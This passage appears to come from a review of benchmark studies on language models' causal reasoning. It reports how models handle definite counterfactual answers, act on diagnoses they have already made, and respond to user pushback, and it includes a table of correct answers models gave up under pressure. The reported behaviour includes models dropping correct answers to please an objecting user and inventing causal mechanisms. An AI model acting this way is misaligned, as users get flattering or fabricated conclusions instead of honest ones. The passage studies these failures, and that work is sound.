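Some models also have trouble recognising when a counterfactual has a definite answer. *CausalT5k* reports that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 59.5% of 200 questions that allowed "valid", "invalid" or "conditional", and chose "conditional" too readily in 15% of cases. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the opposite problem and invented causal mechanisms in 34% of cases. Not all of these questions are formal. For example, judging whether Portland would have won six basketball championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan takes knowledge of teams and coaches.

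### Acting on a correct diagnosis

Models often recognise a flaw in a causal claim but ignore it in their final answer. *CausalT5k* reports that five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time on a set of 1,000 cases. In about half of all cases, the model named the flaw but did not change its verdict to match. For example, a model might say that experience confounds a comparison of golf ball brands but still conclude that the brand improves scores.

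*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a paper on auditing models' reasoning, reports the same percentages, but as the share of detected errors that remained uncorrected. Its prompts also already included the type of trap the models faced. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, and the models' diagnoses are less impressive than the first account suggests.

*RAudit* also describes 51 causal cases that no model got right under any form of criticism. Chang and Geng take this as a limit on what criticism can achieve when a model's reasoning is coherent but biased. However, some of these cases may have wrong official answers. They come from *CausalT5k*, whose reviewers agreed with the official answers 94% of the time, so we would expect about 60 disputed answers in 1,000.

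### Giving way under pressure

An objection that contains no new premise shouldn't change the answer to a formal question. *CausalT5k* tests whether models follow this rule, using 304 cases in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
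| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answers were nearly all correct, but it changed three quarters of them. GPT-3.5 had the best final score only because it changed all of its many wrong answers. In a yes-or-no test, changing a wrong answer corrects it without any causal reasoning.

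Models seem especially prone to abandoning correct answers on causal questions. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng found that models abandoned 30.1% of their correct answers on causal cases but only 2.1% on school mathematics. One likely reason is that a model can recheck a sum, while a story leaves more doubt about what the premises include. Nobody has shown that the gap would be as large for questions with an explicit graph, where a model can use d-separation to check its answer just as mechanically.

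GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, are the newest models in the pressure test. Their results differ so much that skill at causal reasoning is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model will stand by its conclusions.
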